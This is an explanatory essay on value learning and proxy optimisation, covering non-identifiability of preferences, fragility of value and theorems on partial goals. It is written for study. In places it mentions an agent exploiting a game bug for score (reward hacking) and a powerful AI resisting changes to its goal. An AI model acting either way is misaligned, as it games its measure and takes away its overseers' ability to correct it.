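# Including too many or too few human preferences when an AI learns values

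## Two ways to get a person's values wrong

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or judgements. Designers turn to it because programming human preferences directly is close to impossible, as *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues. Even small hand-written goals can go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing in circles. The score was a proxy, a goal that stands in for the true one and only partly matches it.

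A value learner usually produces a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better, which an agent then tries to maximise. A function that scores single steps is usually called a reward function. The machine-learning researcher Rohin Shah explained on the podcast AXRP (2020) that so much work took this form because researchers expected a superintelligent system to behave like a maximiser of expected utility, so what remained seemed to be supplying the right function. The natural way to find it was inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI watches people act and infers the function that would explain their choices. By the time of the interview, Shah no longer believed that a superintelligent system would have to behave like such a maximiser. He also pointed out that existing techniques wrongly assumed that people choose optimally. People have biases, which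 are regular tendencies in choice or judgement that do not reflect what they value.

An AI that is working out what someone values can make two errors. Under-inclusion is leaving out something the person does value. Over-inclusion is keeping something that is only a bias, a habit or an error, or that the AI should not serve for some other reason. Nearly everyone fears touching fire and is content to have that fear, so ignoring it would be under-inclusion. Many people who fear flying have a meta-preference, a preference about their own preferences, to lose that fear, so recording it as a value would be over-inclusion. Many other fears fall in between. People on a rollercoaster do not want real terror, but they would feel cheated if the ride felt as safe as it is.

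### What behaviour leaves open

The two fears look alike to an observer because the person keeps away in both cases. Owain Evans, who studies how to infer preferences from people with biases, gave the Future of Life Institute an everyday example. You promise to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you can't resist. Your choice could reflect a bias, or you could value living for the moment.

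Gorman and Armstrong point out that people often do not say what they really want, and that inferring what they want from their actions requires assuming they are rational. They also describe an experiment on web links in which some clicks came from users who could not find the information they were looking for. A system that treated every click as a preference would show those users more links like the ones that had not helped them.

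Some ambiguity would remain even if people chose perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem, by which an expert's behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "shaping" term, however rich the data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats the same problem as it arises in economics, writes the family of indistinguishable rewards as

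r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) T(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where s is the present situation, a the action, T the probability of each next situation s′, β the discount on the future, and h any function that assigns numbers to situations. Whatever h adds on arrival in a situation it subtracts on departure, so the same choices stay best. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this older ambiguity as manageable, since an observer who could watch an optimal agent in enough different environments would remove it. Their own result concerns agents who may be irrational, and there more watching does not help.

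### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

The argument begins by granting the AI everything that observation could supply. It already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. It then has to explain the policy by two things it cannot see. One is her reward function, what she wants. The other is her planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions, with all her reasoning, biases and lapses inside it. A pair of the two is compatible with her if

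planner(reward function) = policy

or in words, if someone with those wants who chose in that way would do exactly what she does.

Suppose a person eats cake at every opportunity. She may love cake and choose well, or she may hate cake and choose so badly that she reliably picks what she likes least. Or she may care about nothing, and eating cake is simply what she does. All three explanations predict that she will keep eating cake whenever she can.

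The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, however ill-matched, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The resulting harm can be measured as regret, the gap between the best available result and the actual one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible level under some reward function it cannot rule out.

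The natural remedy, preferring simple explanations as scientists do, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any compatible pair yields the policy when you run it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because each needs only the policy plus a few lines of code. One gives the cake eater a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, so she appears perfectly rational. Another reverses both the reward and the planner, so she appears to always choose what she values least. A third sets every reward to zero and uses a planner that just repeats the policy, so she appears to want nothing.

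A designer could ban those by hand, but a sign flip is harder to ban. It negates both members of the correct pair, so the wants assigned to her are the reverse of the true ones, and her planner aims at the reverse of whatever goes into it. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. An AI therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to tell her values from their exact negative. If it settled on the negative, it would take cake away from a woman who loves it and score that as a success.

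In the short post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a case from physics. A theory in which invisible angels push particles about exactly as general relativity predicts would make the same forecasts as general relativity, so nobody needs to care whether it is true. But the choice between two sets of preferences matters even when both predict the same human behaviour, because an AI that maximised one could produce a very different world from an AI that maximised the other. A commenter gave the example of someone who avoids heroin but would act as though she wanted it after trying it. An AI could therefore class her present abstinence as a mistake.

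The last part of the argument, that the reasonable pair (the one that fits human judgement about what is a bias) is more complex than the absurd ones, is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Their main evidence is the amount of detail a reasonable pair must contain. In one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is this anchoring and how much is taste. But a very complicated brain produces the human policy, and nobody has proved that any program much shorter than the reasonable pair would generate it. If none would, the reasonable pair would be about as complex as the absurd ones, including the sign-flipped pair, and the AI still could not choose between them.

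Common sense can rule out some of the absurd pairs, but only by adding assumptions about what people want. When Armstrong gave an informal version of the result in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader replied that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. This refutes the idea that he always does what he least wants only if we already assume that he would dislike being stabbed, and that assumption did not come from watching him. Armstrong answered that each such assumption removes one batch of wrong reward functions but leaves a great many that are simpler than the right one, and that a designer who keeps adding assumptions until only the right one remains has in effect written the values in by hand. The reader doubted that it would take so many assumptions, and they did not settle the number.

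Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and they liken the gap to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. People make these assumptions without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing, which is so obvious that hardly anyone would think to write it down. Another of their examples is the instruction to "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". An AI would need something like this to remove the fear of flying but keep the fear of fire.

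Later work has tried to loosen the assumptions about how people choose. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored whether an AI could learn people's biases from data, instead of researchers having to specify each one. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to the usual assumption that all human error comes from one fixed level of rationality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and doubts that many of the recorded judgements express preferences people held before they were asked.

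### What it costs to keep the wrong thing

If an AI cannot distinguish values from biases with certainty, it will include some biases among the values it learns, and how much that matters depends on which biases they are. Many are harmless quirks. A commenter on *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, another of Armstrong's posts, imagined someone who wants something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon. A shop can accommodate this preference at almost no expense, even if the customer would not defend it on reflection.

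Some biases get in the way of other things a person wants. Armstrong's examples are the fear of flying and the public obsession with terrorism. An AI that gave full weight to the fear of flying might keep someone from ever visiting a sister overseas.

Gorman and Armstrong measured this sort of loss in a small simulation. Each day, a website offers each of 150 users one of 1,000 videos. Five numbers describe what a user enjoys, and five more describe how well tricks such as cliffhangers work on that user. When a recommender used all ten numbers to maximize completed viewings, users finished the video about 77% of the time. They ended up worse off than if they had done something else, scoring about −2.4 on a scale where the alternative activity counts as 0. When a recommender always picked the video the user would like best, users finished it only about 46% of the time but scored about 3. The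 simulation assumes that the tricks give no enjoyment, so it isn't evidence of how common such losses are. It does show how a designer who uses completed viewings to measure what people value could see that measure rise while users become worse off.

A third kind of preference opposes other values. A man may want his rival to suffer, and this need not be a mistake, since he may still want it after thinking it over. A quirk wastes a little effort and a more serious bias gets in the way, but an AI that served this wish well would work directly against the rival's interests and against any kindness the man also values. Better planning perhaps makes quirks and biases easier to satisfy, but it makes the harm from this kind of preference worse.

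### A rule for doubtful items

Suppose a designer has one candidate, such as a person's dislike of flying, and must either keep it or drop it. Let p be the probability that it is a real value. Dropping it does harm only if it was real, and keeping it does harm only if it was not. The designer should therefore keep it if

p × (cost of omitting it) > (1 − p) × (cost of keeping it wrongly)

which is the same as keeping it whenever p is larger than the cost of wrongful keeping divided by the sum of the two costs.

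If omitting a real preference causes a loss of 100 and keeping a false one causes a loss of 1, the designer should keep any candidate whose probability of being real is above 1/101, or about 1%. A candidate with a 5% chance of being real stays in, because dropping it carries an expected loss of 5 and keeping it an expected loss of 0.95. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If omitting a real preference causes a loss of 1 and keeping a false one causes a loss of 3, the threshold rises to 75%, and the designer should drop even a candidate that is 70% likely to be real.

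The rule is only meant to keep the argument clear. It assumes a yes-or-no choice, though a designer could also keep an item at reduced weight. It also assumes that items are independent, though one value may be worth little without another, and a thousand quirks that each matter little could together matter a lot. Finally, the rule needs a value for p, which observation can't always supply. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, watching the person for longer won't change their relative probability, so the normative assumptions have to set p between them.

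Even people who agree on how likely a preference is to be valid could disagree about whether to keep it, because they may weigh the two errors differently. Someone thinking of cruelty, or of a fear that keeps a person from her family, may judge wrongly including a preference to be about three times as bad as wrongly omitting one. Armstrong's advice to keep doubtful preferences makes sense if omission is much worse. He thinks it is, because he considers value fragile, so that losing a single valid preference could destroy most of the value of the others.

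## A mind that has every human value except boredom

The claim that value is fragile comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines a mind that has almost all of human morality but no dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Nothing about the experience is bad, and a person might be glad to have it once.

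Boredom in this sense is more specific than a dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky notes in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with changing their beliefs to fit the evidence, though people do both all their lives. They want novelty in the activities between those extremes, the ones that can teach them something. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time. So a mind with a rule against repetition could still end up in the bad future if the rule counted a change of colour as something new.

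The essay also describes two similar cases. In one, a mind wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these. Yudkowsky grants that a mind pursuing both the feelings and the real things would make a good future, so this case lacks only the connection between the feelings and real events. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy what it finds. He says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

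Yudkowsky draws a limited conclusion from these cases. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he writes, but more than one possible blow would. For most human values, leaving out just that one might still do only modest harm. He does not say how many omissions would be fatal, though *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three values and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. *Value is Fragile* also opens with a much wider claim: the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky says that this claim relies on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he does not try to defend it in full.

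### Why one omission could cost so much

Suppose a person values the best experience at 1 the first time and at half the previous amount each time after that, while a mind without boredom values every replay at 1. After three plays, the total is 1.75 for the person and 3 for the mind. After a million plays, it is just under 2 for the person and a million for the mind. If a million different experiences were available instead, each worth 1 to the person, the replays would have lost her 99.9998% of the possible value. With a weaker mind that could manage only three plays, she would have lost about 42%.

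Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes strong optimisation, meaning that the mind searches very widely and pushes what it finds very far. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) describes the general mechanism, called extremal Goodhart. Two ways of ranking outcomes can agree well over a familiar range but stop agreeing once a powerful search goes far outside it. The top-ranked outcome on the slightly wrong ranking may then be no better, on the right one, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith adds that the argument is not airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

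The replay also lasts for ever only if nobody stops it. Yudkowsky says that once the values that favour a better future are gone, nothing remains that would want to restore them. But if a person noticed the problem on the third replay and could change the mind's goals, very little would be lost. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that value is fragile when an AI has long-term goals of its own and pursues them extremely hard. He thinks designers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to escape human control, because its values could be somewhat wrong without causing disaster. He was reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and as he understands them, they agree that this is the better near-term aim but expect it to fail too. Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely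 on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power when their drives are strange.

Finally, the other values must not be able to make up for the missing one. Suppose a future has ten good features, each worth 1 when fully present. Removing one leaves 9 out of 10 if their values add up, but 0 if they multiply. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* represents the value of the future as a product of this kind, so doing badly on any one factor can lose most of the value. The research organisation Forethought reaches a similar view in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) but concedes that it is not intuitively obvious. It would mean turning down many futures that seem wonderful, even if they were guaranteed, for a 60–40 gamble between a near-ideal future and extinction. Carlsmith's reaction to one of Yudkowsky's cases also suggests that multiplication is too strict. He is not keen on a universe full of bliss without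 contact with reality, but he would give up a lot to have it instead of one full of paperclips.

### Whether boredom would come back by itself

A mind without boredom might still have reason to seek novelty, because any capable agent has to try new things to find good ones. Yudkowsky argues that this kind of exploration stops when it is no longer useful. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better ways to gather material and make clips. Each further search would find less, and eventually the AI would spend nearly all its time repeating the best method it knew. People are different because they want some novelty even when they have nothing to gain by it.

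Suppose such an AI has 1,000 days left and makes 100 clips a day, and it loses a day's output whenever it tests a new method. If a test has a 1% chance of adding 20 clips a day, the expected gain is about 200 clips, which is more than the 100 lost. Later, the chance may be only 0.1% and the improvement 5 clips a day. The expected gain is then about 5 clips, so the AI should stop testing new methods.

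Readers returned to the point in comments on an announcement of Yudkowsky's later paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). One insisted that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom while most possibilities are still unexplored. Another asked whether that was like saying they experience hunger whenever they need to eat. The comparison is good because an agent can seek out new things, or fuel, without caring about either for its own sake.

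Yudkowsky's answer is weaker where the world keeps changing, because an agent with rivals may have to keep learning for as long as it has them. He considers the idea that evolution would eliminate minds that tolerate repetition, and replies that human boredom is only one algorithm that evolution happened to produce. His reply is a reason to doubt that other minds would love novelty as people do, but it doesn't show that they could settle into a routine without losing to competitors. Endless replay is most plausible for a mind that already controls everything, and nobody could correct such a mind.

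This mind also probably lacks more than one value. The future Yudkowsky hopes for includes learning, discovering and choosing freely. A mind that cared about learning would have a reason to stop repeating an experience once it had nothing left to learn from it. The endless replay therefore requires a mind that lacks this value too, along with any other that favors variety. Where human values overlap like this, leaving one out may do less harm than the example suggests.

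### Simple futures, and people who would want them

A future can be repetitive even if no human value is missing. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), posted on the forum Less Wrong, Wei Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. The alien cares about this far more than about anything else. While he has no way to create orgasmium, he behaves much like anyone else. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple, even though his values are as complex as any human's.

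Dai thought people might resemble the alien in one respect. They could satisfy most of their wants with a small part of a galaxy, and perhaps only a few wants would keep growing with the resources available. An AI with just those few could then deliver almost everything people care about, and designers might even be able to write them in by hand. But Dai added that this holds only if values add together. Where one value multiplies another, the AI needs both. Boredom seems to multiply other values, because it lowers the worth of each repeat of something good, so even Dai's short list would probably have to include it.

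Some people might not want an AI's values to include boredom. Readers of *In Praise of Boredom* objected that plenty of people enjoy bowling, or playing Mario Kart thousands of times, and one asked whether this was Yudkowsky's concept of boredom and not the human one. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse repeating the best experience forever, or living in an experience machine, a device that supplies perfect experiences without contact with reality. If an AI learned the values of one of these friends, leaving out boredom would not be an error, and adding a demand for novelty would be over-inclusion.

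Carlsmith points out that the argument from strong optimisation should also apply between humans, since it sets no lower limit on how small a difference in values can matter. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each fill the universe with something the other finds worthless. One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that people's selfish wants would eventually be satisfied, and he asks whether designers could give an AI wants that can be satisfied in the same way.

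Carlsmith thinks many humans would make a far better future than paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from imagining that anyone has total control. People with different values live together now partly because none of them has such control. A commenter went further and argued that if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them, which he did not believe. This is a good objection to treating every difference in values as a threat, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's example, in which one mind decides everything. Carlsmith also points out that sharing power would not help much if all the powerful agents were indifferent to people.

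### Small errors and missing values

Each of Yudkowsky's minds lacks something entirely, but an AI that learned values from examples might not go wrong in that way. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who compares values with faces. Faces could be called fragile too, because a picture of one without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face. But machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. They make small mistakes, and the result is still plainly a face. An AI that learned about boredom in a similar way would still have a sense of when people get bored, though that sense might be slightly odd.

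Producing a typical face is much easier than finding the most face-like image possible. A face generator stays close to the pictures it learned from. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, without requiring it to look realistic, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. An AI that maximised a learned utility function would also be searching for an extreme.

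Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove how few mistakes can be enough for such a search to end badly. Their model world has a finite number of possible states, and people give each state a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the AI's values differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states. An AI's value function is catastrophic if, as its optimising power grows without limit, it always drives human value down to the worst level available. If people consider some states better than others but none perfect, a catastrophic function can pass the training test exactly when

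β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

so one wrong state is enough. The AI only has to give the worst state a value of 1, and it will then prefer that state to all others. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains crash. An AI that agrees with people about the other three but values the crash at 1 will cause it.

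People who regard many states as perfect have more protection, because the AI would have to be wrong about all of those states and one more. If 100,000 of a million states were perfect, it would have to be wrong about just over 10% of all states. The theorems show that a catastrophic function can pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. The railway error is also small only in that it affects a single state, the crash, which the AI misjudges as badly as possible.

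Errors in how an AI scores plans do limited harm if they are small for every plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the AI's score for every available plan is within ε of the true score, the plan it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it can overrate its own choice by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. With scores out of 100 and errors of at most 1, people lose at most 2 points.

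Grace's doubt is sound if learned values stay close to the true ones for every plan the AI's search might reach, including plans that nobody tested. In the calculation about boredom, the mind overvalues three plays by only 1.25, so a designer who tried it on short sequences might think it nearly right. But it overvalues a million plays by almost a million. Realistic generated faces are weak evidence that learned values will stay close, because generating them involves no search for extremes.

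### The price of an omission

A designer who accepts that some omissions are fatal, but can't tell which, has to treat every omission as a risk. Suppose one real value in fifty is like boredom, so that leaving it out does 10,000 units of harm, while leaving out any of the others does 1. Omitting a real value then does about 201 units of harm on average. If wrongly keeping a false value does 1 unit of harm, then under the rule in the previous section, the designer should keep any candidate with more than about a 0.5% chance of being real.

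But that penalty of 1 for keeping a false value is an assumption, and Yudkowsky's examples don't support it, because each of his minds is missing something and none has anything extra. Dai's alien does have an extra value, a wish for orgasmium. Suppose an AI mistakenly attributed that wish to a woman who didn't have it. Even if the AI learned all her real values, she would lose nearly everything, because the added wish outweighs all the others and can always use more resources.

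## A formal model of goals that leave something out

Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile relies on imagined minds, and people who imagine them differently come to different conclusions. A mathematical model requires explicit assumptions, which makes it easier to see which of them lead to a bad outcome. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who includes some of the things people care about in an AI's goal and leaves out the rest. They compare this designer to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because the wish made no exception for food.

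In the model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility function U goes up whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A cost function C also rises with each attribute. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

The designer can change the world only through a robot, which here means any AI agent. She gives it a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world gradually, by any route that stays within the resource limit, and its proxy score converges to the highest score that any feasible state allows. The proxy neither rewards nor penalizes changes to the omitted attributes.

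Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. As the website optimizes this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with every other pair the designers could have chosen.

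### One omitted attribute

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. The world has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Its true value is x + y, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and an AI maximises happiness alone.

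The starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so the AI can use the other 4 to increase happiness without reducing beauty. This raises the total to 6.58, which is almost the best possible. After that, the AI can increase happiness only by reducing beauty.

| Beauty | Most happiness the AI can reach | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
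| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Reducing beauty from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 units of happiness, but reducing it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08. The AI makes both reductions because it counts only happiness. In Neth's version, neither attribute can go below zero, so the AI stops when beauty reaches 0. The last two rows show what would happen if beauty could become negative, as it might if people found ugliness worse than having nothing to look at. A designer who checked only the first stage would see happiness and total value rise together, and might conclude that happiness was a good enough goal.

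### Why the total can fall without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from its goal must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score. They call this unsurprising and point out that the final state might not be bad. If people cared very little about beauty, they might be content with a world that had none.

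Their main theorem gives a condition under which the final state can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction, so moving far enough in any direction leads to states that exceed the resource limit or are worth less than u. When this condition holds, optimising any partial goal eventually lowers true utility to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

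Using the numbers from the table, let u be 6. Among the states worth at least 6, one has the most happiness, because a continuous score always reaches a maximum on a compact set. That state has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. If beauty isn't yet at its floor, the AI can lower it slightly and spend the resources on happiness, which raises its score above 4, higher than in any state worth at least 6. Since the AI keeps approaching the highest score it can reach, its score eventually stays above 4, and from then on the total is below 6. The same argument works for any u. If u is −1,000, the state with the most happiness has beauty at about −1,004, and the AI will go past that too if the floor is lower still.

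The converse of the theorem also holds. If the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a partial goal and a route by which the robot maximises its score while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

The proof makes no assumption about how the robot searches, so a different optimisation method would not prevent the loss. It also doesn't require values to be multiplied together. In the earlier example of a future with ten good features whose values add up, removing one reduced the total by only a tenth. The values in the table add up too, but the loss has no limit because the AI keeps taking resources from beauty to produce happiness.

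Diminishing returns help explain why the condition is plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources that increase uses. They show that the set is compact if three things are true. First, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero. Third, the resources used per unit of increase never fall below some fixed positive amount. People then gain less and less from the attributes in the goal while still losing the others.

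### How far an omitted value can fall

Neth objects that the theorem predicts harm only if the floor is low enough, and it might not be. If the world in his example starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, the total is 4. The AI still drives beauty to zero, but the total ends at 4.25, so people are slightly better off than before.

Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If that limit is 0, every feasible state is worth at least 0, and once the floors are ignored, the set of those states is unbounded and so not compact. Neth shows that an AI can still do harm with such a utility function. He applies an S-shaped function to the total, which keeps the states in the same order but makes each worth between 0 and 1. The AI still sacrifices all the beauty, and people still prefer a balance.

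An omission can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the AI maximises y alone. It puts everything into y, which is what people would have chosen. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how much harm an omission could do than of how often omissions do that much.

The floor also affects how sure a designer needs to be before she keeps a doubtful value. Suppose she knows that happiness matters but isn't sure about beauty. With a floor of zero for both, if beauty matters and she leaves it out, the total ends at 4.25 instead of 6.64, a loss of about 2.4. If beauty doesn't matter and she gives it the same weight as happiness, happiness ends at 3.32 instead of 4.25, a loss of 0.93. Under the rule for doubtful items, she should keep beauty if she thinks it has more than about a 28% chance of mattering. If beauty can fall to −10,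 she loses about 12.3 by wrongly omitting it and 1 by wrongly keeping it, so the threshold drops to about 7.5%. With a floor of −100, the threshold is about 1%.

Armstrong's advice to keep doubtful preferences therefore looks best when ignoring a preference could lead to something much worse than the absence of a good thing. A town can't have fewer than zero paintings, but an AI that ignored people's wish to avoid pain could cause an enormous amount of it. The calculation also assumes that the designer doesn't give beauty too much weight. If she mistakenly valued it nine times as much as happiness, the AI would spend nine tenths of its resources on beauty, and happiness would end at 1.

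### Limiting how far the AI goes

The theorem assumes that the robot pursues its goal as far as it can, but an AI in Neth's world that stopped after using up the spare resources would leave people better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They study fixed goals that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about. Under their conditions, almost any such goal leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough, and a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information about what she wants to specify a safe one.

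Random behaviour is safe in the model. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. A coding agent that manages software for an energy grid would also be unlikely to do serious damage if it acted at random, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. But a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

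Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to find. In the table, the total is highest when happiness reaches 3.58 and falls back to its starting level by the time happiness reaches 4. A designer who can't measure beauty would see only that happiness was still rising.

### Holding the rest of the world still

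Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. Both still assume compactness, and also assume that utility has diminishing returns and cost does not. In the first, the robot still maximises a partial goal, but it must keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. The designer scores the mentioned attributes by the utility they would produce with everything else unchanged, so every gain in the robot's score is an equal gain in true utility. In Neth's example, the AI would raise happiness from 3 to 3.58 and then stop, because going further would reduce beauty.

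This remedy lets the designer leave beauty out of the goal without deciding how much it matters. But the AI still has to recognise when it is changing beauty, or any of the many other things that nobody has listed. Some researchers have tried to get around this by penalising changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. The restriction can also prevent improvements. If the world had started with 1 unit of happiness and about 4.17 of beauty, it would already have been using all its resources. An AI told to increase happiness and leave beauty alone could not have increased happiness, even though people would have welcomed giving up some beauty for more happiness.

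### Changing the goal along the way

The other remedy lets the designer update the goal. At regular intervals, she checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This alone does not guarantee that she avoids a loss, because before the first check a badly behaved robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in one it was told to increase. She can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

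Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. It can still reduce an omitted attribute, but only to increase the attributes in its goal. The designer should then choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are the ones people currently gain the most from per unit of resources. As long as the robot makes only small changes before the next check, true utility will rise.

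Suppose Neth's world starts with 1 unit of happiness and 4 of beauty, for a total of 5. Happiness takes far fewer resources to increase at this point, so the designer tells the AI to maximise it. The AI can raise the total to 6.64 by bringing both attributes to 3.32. They then have the same sensitivity, and the designer has to switch the AI off. If she doesn't, the AI will keep taking resources from beauty, as it does in the table.

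The AI must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they change its goal. The designer must also know at each check which of the L attributes matter most, including those that aren't in the current goal. This is realistic if she knows what she values but can't build all of it into the AI, and less realistic if she doesn't yet know everything she values. She might discover she cares about variety only after it has started to disappear, though she could still add it to the goal if she noticed in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work.

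Neither remedy alone is guaranteed to reach the best possible state, but repeatedly applying a combination of them eventually does, provided the assumptions behind both hold. At each step, the designer names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot shifts resources between those two while keeping all the others fixed.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Listing everything people value would avoid all this, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers routinely can't do so, for much the same reasons that people can't write complete contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that such contracts are usually impossible. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't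 specify what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

People writing a contract can't foresee everything, and working out more terms takes time and money. They also leave out things a court couldn't check. Designers of AI goals face similar limits. They overlook situations, decide that further work isn't worth the effort, or want something no known method can teach an AI. They may also leave a gap on purpose and fill it when they know more, as people do when they plan to renegotiate a contract. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a powerful AI might resist the change, and might have to be compensated for giving up its original goal.

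An incomplete contract can be worse than a fixed salary if it rewards the wrong part of the job. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better, even though test scores measure something parents care about. Similarly, adding a real value to an AI's goal can make the outcome worse. In Neth's example, an AI with no goal would leave the total at 6, while one that maximised happiness would reduce it to 4.25. The rule for doubtful items treats each one separately, so it would not account for this effect.

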